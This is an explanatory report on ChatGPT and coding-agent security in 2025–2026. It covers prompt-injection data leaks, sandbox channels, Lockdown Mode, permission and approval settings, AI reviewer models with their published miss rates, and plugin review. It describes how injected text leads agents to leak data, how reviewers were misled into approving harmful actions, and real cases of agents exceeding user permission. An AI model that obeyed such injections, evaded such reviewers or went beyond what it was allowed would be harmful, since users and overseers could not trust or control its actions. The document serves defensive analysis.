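After ShadowLeak, ChatGPT could open web addresses only in the exact form it had received them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Zvika Babo of Radware then found a way to leak data without breaking this rule and reported it in September 2025. The attack, which Babo called ZombieAgent, could also spread to other people by email and plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory so that later conversations leaked too. Radware (2026) claimed that attackers were already exploiting companies' lack of insight into what AI agents do in the cloud, but named no victim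 of ZombieAgent.

The other two flaws involved ChatGPT's code sandbox. OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet in 2023, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a connection that remained open and could expose a user's messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw had been fixed and found no sign of malicious use. Checking the links in ChatGPT's answers would probably not have prevented the leak, because the data left through the sandbox.

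In September 2026, Check Point showed that one user's sandbox could pass information to another's through an internal service for software packages. In its test, ChatGPT read a connected Gmail account and sent the data to the attacker while the visible conversation continued normally. ETN's Finnish report *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* notes that the only sign was a small message that ChatGPT had used Gmail.

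All five were demonstrations by researchers, so they aren't evidence of how often criminals used these channels, if at all. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that criminals didn't use them, particularly for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, because a victim's own security tools would have recorded nothing.

### Checks on links and web addresses

Any web address that ChatGPT opens can carry private data to the site's owner, as image addresses did in 2023. OpenAI added its first check that December, but did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways around it, and the Mac and iPhone apps at first did not have it at all, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The current method, which OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes, works as follows:

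1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages, builds an index of the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If it isn't, ChatGPT looks for another website or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

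In the Drive example, the supplier's proposal might cause ChatGPT to add a salary from a payroll file to a web address. That address would almost certainly be new, so ChatGPT would not load it automatically. It would load a published news article because the article's address was public before the conversation began.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but found it insufficient because a trusted site may redirect visitors to one the attacker controls. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and people who see too many warnings may start clicking through them.

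A related system, Safe Url, is meant to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has ChatGPT try another approach. OpenAI applies it to searches and page visits in deep research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser.

Links that users click themselves need a different balance between privacy and usefulness, because some personal information in them is helpful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user in London who wants to buy a car. ChatGPT might offer a link to a search page for London, which would reveal to the car site where the user lives. ChatGPT asks users to approve certain links, including every link to a site whose owner has told OpenAI not to catalogue it, so a prompt doesn't necessarily mean that a site is suspicious.

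Rehberger called the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information could still leak, and he suggested preventing ChatGPT from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. He also warned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the check and might leave it out of new features, as had happened with the Mac and iPhone apps.

The check also doesn't verify that a page is truthful, and a public page containing a prompt injection passes like any other.

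### Limits on what apps can send

ChatGPT can leak data by emailing a document or sharing a Drive file with the wrong person, and a check on web addresses doesn't prevent this. OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise workspaces set parameter constraints, which are rules about the values that ChatGPT may send to a tool. For example, a company can allow emails only to its own domain, or let ChatGPT share Drive files only with colleagues.

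A company could also use the same controls to limit email searches to messages from approved senders, or to let ChatGPT read GitHub issues only from the company's own repositories. The email limit would exclude hostile messages from strangers, but also genuine ones from new customers.

ChatGPT's software enforces the constraints regardless of what the model has read. The model also receives the rules in advance, so it can explain why it can't send a file and suggest an alternative. However, a rule that allows any address at the company doesn't prevent ChatGPT from sending payroll data to the wrong colleague.

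A company can also claim its email domain with OpenAI to stop employees from connecting work accounts to personal ChatGPT accounts, where none of these rules would apply. If an employee then tries to connect the company's SharePoint files to a personal account, OpenAI rejects the connection.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that closes many of ChatGPT's outgoing channels at once. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The June release included free accounts.

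OpenAI intended the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that most users don't need it. The mode limits web browsing to cached copies of pages that OpenAI already has, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. If a hostile document makes ChatGPT look up an address that contains private data, the attacker's server should never receive the request. However, search results may be out of date or missing.

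The table lists the main restrictions in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in early December 2026.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What users can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached content only | Search the available copies |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers | Upload and generate images |
| Deep research | Off | Ask for an answer in an ordinary chat |
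| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off | Do the task themselves |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't approve network access for generated code | Use code that needs no network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Upload the files by hand |

These restrictions cover the channels used in two of the earlier attacks. AgentFlayer relied on ChatGPT loading an image from the web, and ShadowLeak relied on deep research opening a web address.

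Willison (2026) approved of the mode because it relies on fixed rules. An attacker may be able to trick an AI filter into allowing a request, but can't use a disabled feature. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. This seems right, although the default settings do include the address checks. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied that losing features was worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

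### Apps on personal and company accounts

Lockdown Mode treats connected apps differently depending on who manages the account.

| | Personal and self-serve Business accounts | Managed workspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Who turns the mode on | The user, in the security settings | An administrator, by assigning a role |
| Live access to apps | Blocked if it conflicts with the mode's protections | Depends on the workspace's settings |
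| Write actions | Blocked if they conflict with the mode's protections | Depends on the workspace's settings |
| Who chooses the available apps | OpenAI's rules | The administrator |

The rule was simpler when the mode reached personal accounts in June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode allowed connectors with synced data but blocked live access and write actions. A synced connector copies content into OpenAI's index in advance, so a search doesn't send a request to the outside service. A user could search the synced copy of a contract in Drive, for example, but couldn't have ChatGPT share the original.

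Under the current wording, the mode blocks live access and write actions only if they conflict with its protections, so it is harder to predict what a particular app can do. ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents are explicitly listed as unavailable.

In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app, because a company may depend on some of them. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, so a careless administrator could turn on the mode and still leave ChatGPT able to email anyone.

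OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. It classes all actions in untrusted apps as high-risk, including reads, because even a search can reveal private information to the app's operator. Write actions in trusted apps are also high-risk if an attacker might see the result, such as a comment on a document that the company shares with outsiders.

OpenAI rates three other uses as medium risk: reading from a trusted app, searching an index that administrators manage, and writing where only trusted people can see the result. Reading from a trusted app is unlikely to leak data by itself, but the app can supply confidential data that another app then sends out. Administrators therefore have to assess apps in combination as well as separately.

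If one role gives an employee access to an app and the Lockdown Mode role restricts it, the restriction applies. A workspace owner has to remove the employee from the Lockdown Mode role to restore access.

### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model, and cached pages can contain them too. An injection in the supplier's proposal could still make ChatGPT leave a penalty clause out of its summary, which might cost the company more than a leaked file would.

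Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, so it might block a leak without removing an instruction that an attack like ZombieAgent had planted there. That instruction could then take effect if a user with a personal account turned the mode off for a single chat.

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access. A user who has given Codex internet access has to restrict it separately, for example with the network proxy. Alongside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label, which appears on Codex's internet access setting and explains the risk but does not block anything.

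In June, turning on Lockdown Mode turned off developer mode, which gives ChatGPT access to custom tool servers, and vice versa. The Decoder also reported this in *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. The restriction made sense because a custom server receives whatever ChatGPT sends it. OpenAI's current help page no longer mentions the restriction, so users who need both modes would have to check what their account allows.

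Check Point found a channel that the mode did not cover. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written, and OpenAI ran these previews in a sandbox. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the sandbox's permissions still let a preview open a window outside it. An attacker could then send out conversation data or show the user a fake sign-in page.

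The attack could begin when a user chatted with a malicious custom GPT. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reported that messages could then leak without a click in ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked. Fixed rules are reliable only for the channels they cover, and OpenAI had overlooked this one.

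OpenAI has also changed how it describes prompt injection. In June, it wrote in its questions and answers on Lockdown Mode that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". In the December version, it calls prompt injection a known security risk when an AI system processes untrusted content.

OpenAI designed the mode to "substantially reduce" the risk of data theft, but its help page gives no measurement of the effect. A useful test would run the same attacks with the mode on and off, and count how many ordinary tasks the mode prevents. Without such figures, administrators can't tell how much safer the mode makes their users, though they can check which channels it closes.

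## Permission settings and approval prompts, 2025–2026

Lockdown Mode closes whole channels, but OpenAI intends it for a small group of people. Everyone else relies more on a permission setting, which determines when ChatGPT must ask before reading from a connected app or changing something in it.

### Four permission levels

The table is based on OpenAI's August 2026 help page, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. "General settings" means the default for a whole account or workspace.

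| Level | When ChatGPT asks | Where users may find it |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Before it reads app information or makes a change | General settings and some individual apps or accounts |
| Allow read actions | Before it makes a change | General settings and some individual apps or accounts |
| Allow low-risk actions | Before some higher-risk actions; it may refuse others | General settings and some individual apps or accounts |
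| Allow all actions | Never, for actions the app supports | Only some individual apps or accounts |

OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* still listed the same four levels in November. "Allow low-risk actions" is the default unless another setting overrides it, so people who connect a calendar and never open the settings will normally have this level.

Users can set a different permission level for each connected account if the app supports it. Someone with two mailboxes could have ChatGPT always ask before it opens the work one, but let it read the private one without asking. The choice isn't available everywhere, and members of a company workspace may see only the prompts set by their administrator's policy.

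OpenAI warns that "Allow all actions" carries elevated risk and refers users to its explanation of Elevated Risk labels. It also leaves the option out of the general settings, which is a stronger precaution than a label because users cannot turn off approval prompts for every app with one click.

### What counts as a higher-risk action

OpenAI writes that an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include:

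- anything sent to other people, such as emails, comments and invitations
- new, altered or deleted files and records
- different settings for an account's security or for who has access
- purchases and other payments
- disclosure of sensitive details, for example about someone's health, money or identity

OpenAI's list of actions that may need review includes booking a meeting, because that sends an invitation. The list also covers almost anything else an app can change, including creating an ordinary file. OpenAI doesn't say that these actions will always need review, so users can't tell in advance whether ChatGPT will ask before it adds a line to a shared note.

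"Allow read actions" is easier to predict, but the email theft that Willison described in 2023 began with a read action, and this setting would let ChatGPT open the mailbox without a prompt. With a custom server, the setting also relies on the server's own labels for which tools only read.

### What a saved approval does not override

When an action needs approval, ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can refuse the action or allow it once. Some cards also let the user approve future low-risk actions from the same connected account, or choose "Always allow", which ends the prompts for supported actions.

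OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces, or for connections that are available automatically or actions that need additional safety review. A saved approval can't override workspace restrictions, the permissions the outside service grants, or OpenAI's safety protections. ChatGPT may still refuse a sensitive action without showing an approval card.

Switching an app back to "Always ask" doesn't disconnect it or cancel the access the user granted, so a user who no longer trusts an app has to disconnect the account.

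OpenAI applies a stricter rule to financial plugins, requiring separate confirmation of every transaction, such as a share trade, in a process that the financial provider controls. A saved permission for the app doesn't count as confirmation. The last check therefore takes place outside the conversation, so a model that has been misled by text can't confirm the transaction.

Some tasks now start without the user. Eligible users can have ChatGPT run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, which lets any sender start the task. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action. If the permission level allows the action without approval, the task would not pause, so the level matters more here than in a conversation the user is watching.

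### Did ChatGPT stop asking before every change?

OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 whitepaper on app security that ChatGPT requires user confirmation before external write actions. Two months later, its help page described a permission level that approves low-risk actions automatically. The whitepaper is for Enterprise customers, while the help page also covers personal accounts.

That doesn't explain the difference, because the whitepaper contradicts itself. Two pages after the statement about confirmation, it lists settings that an Enterprise administrator may choose. These range from confirming every read and write, to confirming only important or sensitive actions, to broader use without routine prompts. They correspond closely to the four levels on the help page. So in June, confirmation of every write was at most a standard setting, not a fixed rule for all workspaces.

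Approval requirements seem to have loosened for some users. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, posted on OpenAI's forum by June, a user complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it updated a page property in Notion, a note-taking and planning service. The user approved every request and wanted an option to always allow them. By August, OpenAI's help page listed such an option for eligible personal accounts.

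One post isn't enough to establish when OpenAI made the change or which plans it affected, and the user didn't mention a plan. The most likely account is that ChatGPT asked for approval before most write actions in early 2026, that administrators could already relax that requirement, and that OpenAI had extended similar choices to personal accounts by August.

### Layers in a managed workspace

In a company workspace, approval is the last of several controls. The table shows how the controls OpenAI lists apply to an employee who wants ChatGPT to book a meeting.

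| Layer | Who decides | What it settles in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin installation | Administrator | Whether the calendar plugin is available |
| App access | Administrator | Whether the calendar app inside the plugin works |
| Roles | Administrator, on Enterprise and Edu plans | Whether this employee's group may use the app |
| Account authorization | Employee or administrator, with the calendar provider | Which calendar ChatGPT reaches, and with which scopes |
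| Allowed actions | Administrator | Whether ChatGPT may create events, or only read them |
| Approvals | Workspace policy, and sometimes the employee | Whether ChatGPT asks before it creates this event |

Every layer must allow the booking. If the administrator has switched off event creation, for instance, the employee can't override that by approving the request. The first five layers work even if nobody is paying attention when the request is made, so a company protects itself more reliably by removing an action it doesn't need than by asking employees to approve it.

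Many apps are on by default in Business workspaces, while new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set turned on. Enterprise and Edu administrators can give different groups different apps. OpenAI advises them to start with a small pilot group whose members have different access rights, and to check that the same request shows each member only what that person is allowed to see.

If an administrator allows all of an app's read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that turns on any action the app adds later. An app approved for editing documents could then gain the ability to share them without further approval. Administrators can instead enable only new read actions, or keep all new actions off until they have reviewed them.

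Controls on a synced app's direct actions don't necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from OpenAI's index of the app's content. If an administrator turns off reading in a file store, for example, ChatGPT might still be able to answer questions from the synced copy.

OpenAI exports logs of what ChatGPT sent to an app and what the app returned, so companies can check them afterwards. It aims to deliver 99% of events within 30 minutes and keeps the files for 30 days. The logs help with investigations but usually arrive too late to stop an email from going out.

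### Restricting email to one domain

Parameter constraints, such as a rule that ChatGPT may send email only to the company's own domain, make the "allowed actions" layer more precise.

Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains instructions to forward a salary list to an outside address. In the worst case, the model obeys. The request then goes through these steps:

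1. The model writes a call to the email tool, with the salary list as the text and the outside address as the recipient.
2. Before the call leaves ChatGPT, software compares the recipient with the administrator's rule.
3. The address is outside the company's domain, so the software rejects the call and the email tool never receives it.

The hostile message can influence everything the model writes, including the recipient's address, but not the software's check of that address. The software just compares the address against a rule that only an administrator can change. The rule still applies even if an employee approves the email without looking at it.

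The salaries could still leave the company in ways the rule doesn't cover. If the tool has a separate field for copied recipients, the administrator has to restrict that field too. A group address at the company may include outside members. ChatGPT could also use another tool to send the salaries, such as in the notes of a calendar invitation, unless a similar rule restricts the guests. A constraint therefore works best when administrators first list every way an app can send something out.

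A rule that allows emails only to colleagues also makes the tool somewhat less useful, since employees who write to customers all day can't work with it. For them, the company has to rely instead on people or automated systems to judge each email.

### People approve almost everything

Approval prompts work only if people read them. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which request approval far more often than a calendar app does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

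A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Evidently they were willing to object when they thought a question was worth their time, and they rarely thought that about a prompt for a single command.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

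Real users might be more careful than the testers, who worked in a special environment with none of their own projects at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The exact percentage may not apply to other people, but it would have to be several times higher for prompts to be a dependable control.

Frequent approval prompts also lead people to bypass them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Since Python can run almost any program, such a rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

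People might judge ChatGPT's app prompts better than a coding agent's, because an email recipient may be easier to assess than a command. Still, the Notion user who approved the same kind of request every time had developed a habit that makes a rare bad request hard to notice.

### Reviewers that replace some prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic now use a second model to answer many approval prompts. OpenAI calls this feature Auto-review in Codex. Most commands run inside the sandbox without review. When a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the planned action, the recent context, the user's intentions and the likely damage. According to OpenAI, the agent can approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it.

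If the reviewer refuses an action, it gives Codex a reason. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex then finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. The session stops after repeated refusals. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex continued another way after four of the refusals, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720.

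Auto-review is optional. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, explains that users of the ChatGPT desktop app must add the mode in the settings and then select it. OpenAI recommends starting with ordinary approval prompts for most tasks.

Anthropic went further and began to make its equivalent, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves at that point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

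1. A scanner checks web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injections, and adds a warning if it finds one.
2. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, run without further review.
3. For other actions, a fast filter answers only yes or no. Anthropic set it to block too much rather than too little.
4. If the filter objects, the model examines the same action again with more careful reasoning and makes the final decision.

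The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in an email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence it. But the reviewer also has less information. If it had to judge the booking of Dana's meeting, it couldn't tell whether the agent took the guest's address from Dana's email or made it up.

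In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. It is also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Published error rates

The table shows how often a reviewer missed harmful actions and how often it blocked harmless ones, where the source reports these rates. It includes the human testers for comparison.

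| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% | 0.4% on separate real traffic |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% on separate real traffic |
| Claude Code, the commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Codex, synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that people had approved |
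| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% of requests that people had approved |
| Human testers | 86.4% | Not given |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't show whether Codex or Claude Code has the better reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer and the human testers judged the same commands, so their decisions can be compared directly. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. Blocking those six as well would have raised the share of blocked commands by less than one percentage point.

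The 17% miss rate is especially important because it comes from real sessions. However, it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to have the work's history deleted.

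Auto mode did far worse on a harder test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of those that did not. Some of the missed actions, such as edits inside the project, never reached the reviewer. Auto mode still missed 70.3% of the actions that exceeded permission and should have reached the reviewer.

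The experiment used constructed scenarios, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's figure. But it shows that the miss rate depends heavily on the cases tested, and the 17% may not hold for every kind of task.

The 0.7% miss rate for Codex covers only three kinds of prompt injection, and it rises to 9.8% when the test includes deleting and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those additional misses not very serious. Testers at OpenAI also misled the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the feature is no guarantee and evaluates only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it wouldn't check the deletion of files inside the project.

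Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked Claude Code's reviewer with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether code was being sent to a public destination, and the miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt injection attempts against complete agents. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Auto mode's reviewer contributed little to Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. In Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review and the sandbox made a much larger difference. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, and the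 test did not include either company's own browser safeguards.

Figures from everyday use are consistent with the experiment's results but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

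### An illustrative calculation

The table applies the published rates to an invented example in which, in one month, a company's agents take 100,000 actions that a person or a program has to review, and 100 of those actions are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| People, at the testers' rate | About 86 | Unknown |
| Claude Code, at the rate for real cases | 17 | About 400 |
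| Codex, at the rate for agents going too far | About 10 | About 900 |
| Claude Code, at the rates in the harder test | 81 | About 19,800 |

In the third row, the reviewer stops 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six is correct. That is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a mistaken refusal. It would be less tolerable if each mistake interrupted a person, who might soon learn to dismiss the reviewer's warnings as well.

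The 17 harmful actions that pass may matter more than the 83 that are stopped, because even one could delete a customer database. Companies can lower the number that pass by using sandboxes and parameter constraints, which are meant to give agents fewer dangerous actions to attempt.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a reviewer will approve a harmful action. If an agent tried three versions of the action, each with an independent 17% chance of approval, the chance that at least one would pass would be 43%. The true figure would probably be lower because similar attempts aren't independent, but this risk is why both companies stop an agent after repeated refusals.

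### Dots, which work while nobody is watching

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and work towards a user's goals between conversations. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Approval prompts are poorly suited to such agents because the user may be asleep when one appears.

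OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, follow ChatGPT's existing app permissions and start with built-in rules about when to ask for approval. They need the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. When dots look for useful work in the background, they have only read-only tools, so they can't send messages or change app content.

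OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before dots act. None of the error rates above come from dots, and a reviewer of shell commands may perform differently when judging a personal email or a hotel booking.

Users can add Custom Rules. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests letting a dot draft emails but requiring approval of the exact wording and recipients before it sends one. It also recommends a rule that a budget is only a limit and doesn't authorize a purchase. These rules are sensible, but some require interpretation. Software can check whether an address belongs to a company, but deciding whether an email commits the user to something takes judgement.

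The protection on a purchase can vary with the payment method. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card saved on a shop's website, so Tom's Guide advises users to set one spending rule that covers every payment method.

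## Plugin directories and marketplaces in 2026: review and tampering

Permission settings limit what an installed tool may do. They protect less well if the developer is dishonest or if someone later replaces the tool with a malicious version. OpenAI therefore checks plugins before listing them in its public directory and keeps scanning their tools afterwards. Coding agents can also install plugins and skills from code repositories and community marketplaces, where attackers have spread malicious ones.

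### What a plugin contains now

In July 2026, OpenAI combined ChatGPT's apps and Codex's plugins into one kind of package. A plugin can combine several apps with skills, which are written instructions for a task. ChatGPT and Codex share one public plugin directory.

OpenAI gives the example of a plugin that drafts a weekly project update. Its apps collect news from Slack and from Linear, a project-tracking service, and its skill contains the template for the update. Plugins can also include extensions, such as forms and full-screen views, and app templates that a workspace administrator must set up. Some plugins contain only skills and connect to no outside service.

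The public directory doesn't accept every component. The table follows the rules in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*.

| Component | What it does | Accepted for the public directory |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Tells the model how to do a task | Yes, after an automated scan |
| Remote MCP server | Offers tools from the developer's server | Yes, but only one connected server per plugin |
| Local MCP server | Offers tools on the user's own computer | Only through a separate process for desktop plugins |
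| Reference to an existing app | Links the plugin to an app outside the package | No |
| Lifecycle hook | Runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session | No |

The ban on hooks is a useful precaution because a hook runs without a request from the model, so a review of the plugin's tools would not cover it. Developers can still distribute a plugin with hooks for people to install by hand in the Codex desktop app, and those people have to judge for themselves whether the hooks are safe.

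OpenAI accepts packages in its own Codex format and in a shared format, Agent Plugins 1.0. It published the shared format on 6 August 2026 with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor code editor. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, describes Agent Plugins as a vendor-neutral way to package skills and MCP server settings. Developers can offer one package to several companies' products, but each company still decides which plugins to admit.

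Some packages contain both a shared manifest and a Codex manifest. If the shared manifest includes settings for OpenAI, OpenAI ignores the Codex manifest instead of merging the two, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out which of two conflicting settings would apply.

### From upload to publication

OpenAI's documentation uses an invented plugin, Acme Notes, which searches and summarises a user's notes. A developer who wanted to publish it would go through these steps:

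1. **Identity.** The developer verifies their own identity or that of their business. The directory shows the verified name as the publisher.
2. **Upload.** The developer uploads the plugin as a ZIP file. Automated checks examine the listing and scan the skills, and the developer can't submit the plugin until the required skill scans have finished successfully.
3. **Domain control.** OpenAI issues a short piece of text, which the developer has to publish at a fixed location on the server's domain or an eligible parent domain.
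4. **Tool scan.** OpenAI connects to the MCP server and records the tools it finds, including their descriptions, input formats and labels.
5. **Test material.** The developer supplies exactly five positive and three negative test cases, a video walkthrough and, if the plugin requires sign-in, a test account with sample data.
6. **Review.** The developer confirms that the plugin complies with OpenAI's policies and submits it. OpenAI sends its decision by email, and the developer can appeal against a rejection.
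7. **Publication.** The developer chooses when to publish the approved version.

Like the domain rules of 2023, the domain check makes it harder to submit someone else's server under a false name, but it doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest.

A positive test case contains a request, the tools that ChatGPT should use and the expected result. For Acme Notes, one request is to summarise the decisions in the user's launch notes. Another is about a project that isn't in the notes, and the plugin should report that it found nothing.

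The negative cases are requests that the plugin should not carry out. The three in the example are to transfer $100, delete all the user's notes, and show notes from a workspace the user can't access. These are good tests of whether a plugin stays within its purpose, which successful searches alone would not show.

However, the developer writes all eight test cases. A dishonest developer would choose requests that the plugin handles well, and could make the server behave properly for the test account. The tests are therefore better at catching broken or carelessly built plugins than deliberately deceptive ones.

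Plugins that contain only skills need neither test cases nor a video, so their review depends more on the automated scan. Skills can be dangerous even without a server. Vaughan cites a study in which Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. The researchers didn't measure how many of these files OpenAI's scan would have caught.

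According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company may use automated scans or manual reviews, and it doesn't promise that a person will try every plugin. OpenAI gave an estimate of how long a review would take in 2023, but it no longer does.

OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection includes failed test cases, servers that reviewers can't reach, tool labels that don't match what a tool does, and tools that return personal data the privacy policy doesn't mention. This last check addresses the mismatch between privacy policies and data collection that Wu and colleagues found in GPT Actions. But reviewers can compare the policy only with the data they see, not with what the developer keeps on the server.

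Users can find an approved plugin through a direct link or by searching for its name, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it. This limits how many people will come across a bad plugin by chance, though its developer can still share the link.

### Rules about what a plugin may do

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address several problems from the earlier plugins and GPTs:

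- **Competition between plugins.** No text that the model reads may tell it to prefer one plugin over others, as Expedia's did in 2023.
- **Passwords and keys.** Plugins may not collect login details or API keys, as one server-management plugin did in 2023.
- **Conversation history.** Tools may not ask for the full conversation or for extra information "just in case".
- **Hidden operations.** Developers have to list each operation as a separate tool. They may not offer one general-purpose tool that can also carry out operations the reviewers never saw.
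- **Concealed instructions.** Encoding or disguising an instruction doesn't exempt it from the rules.

The rule on hidden operations matters most for the review, because permission settings and tool labels work only if each label describes one known operation. No label would accurately describe a tool that could both read and delete notes.

These rules depend on enforcement, which was uneven in 2023. Automated checks now examine every tool description, which should make enforcement more consistent, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many violations the checks find or miss.

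The guidelines prohibit plugins that carry out money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades, but OpenAI's help page has instructions for users whose trades through the Coinbase plugin are still pending. OpenAI presumably makes exceptions for selected financial companies, which then have to follow its stricter confirmation rule.

### What the OpenAI Verified badge covers

Every developer in the public directory has a verified identity, but the OpenAI Verified badge is limited to plugins from selected developers. OpenAI judges these plugins on quality, reliability and usefulness, not security.

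A plugin without the badge isn't necessarily less safe, because its developer may not be part of the programme. Companies can see which plugins have the badge in their admin console or in an exported list, which may be up to 48 hours old. An administrator who allowed only plugins with the badge would probably avoid many poor ones, but would still have to check what data each plugin receives and what actions it can take.

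### One tool added, one changed and one deleted

Developers often change their tools after publication. OpenAI scans each published MCP server daily and compares its tools with the approved definitions, which include each tool's description, input format and labels.

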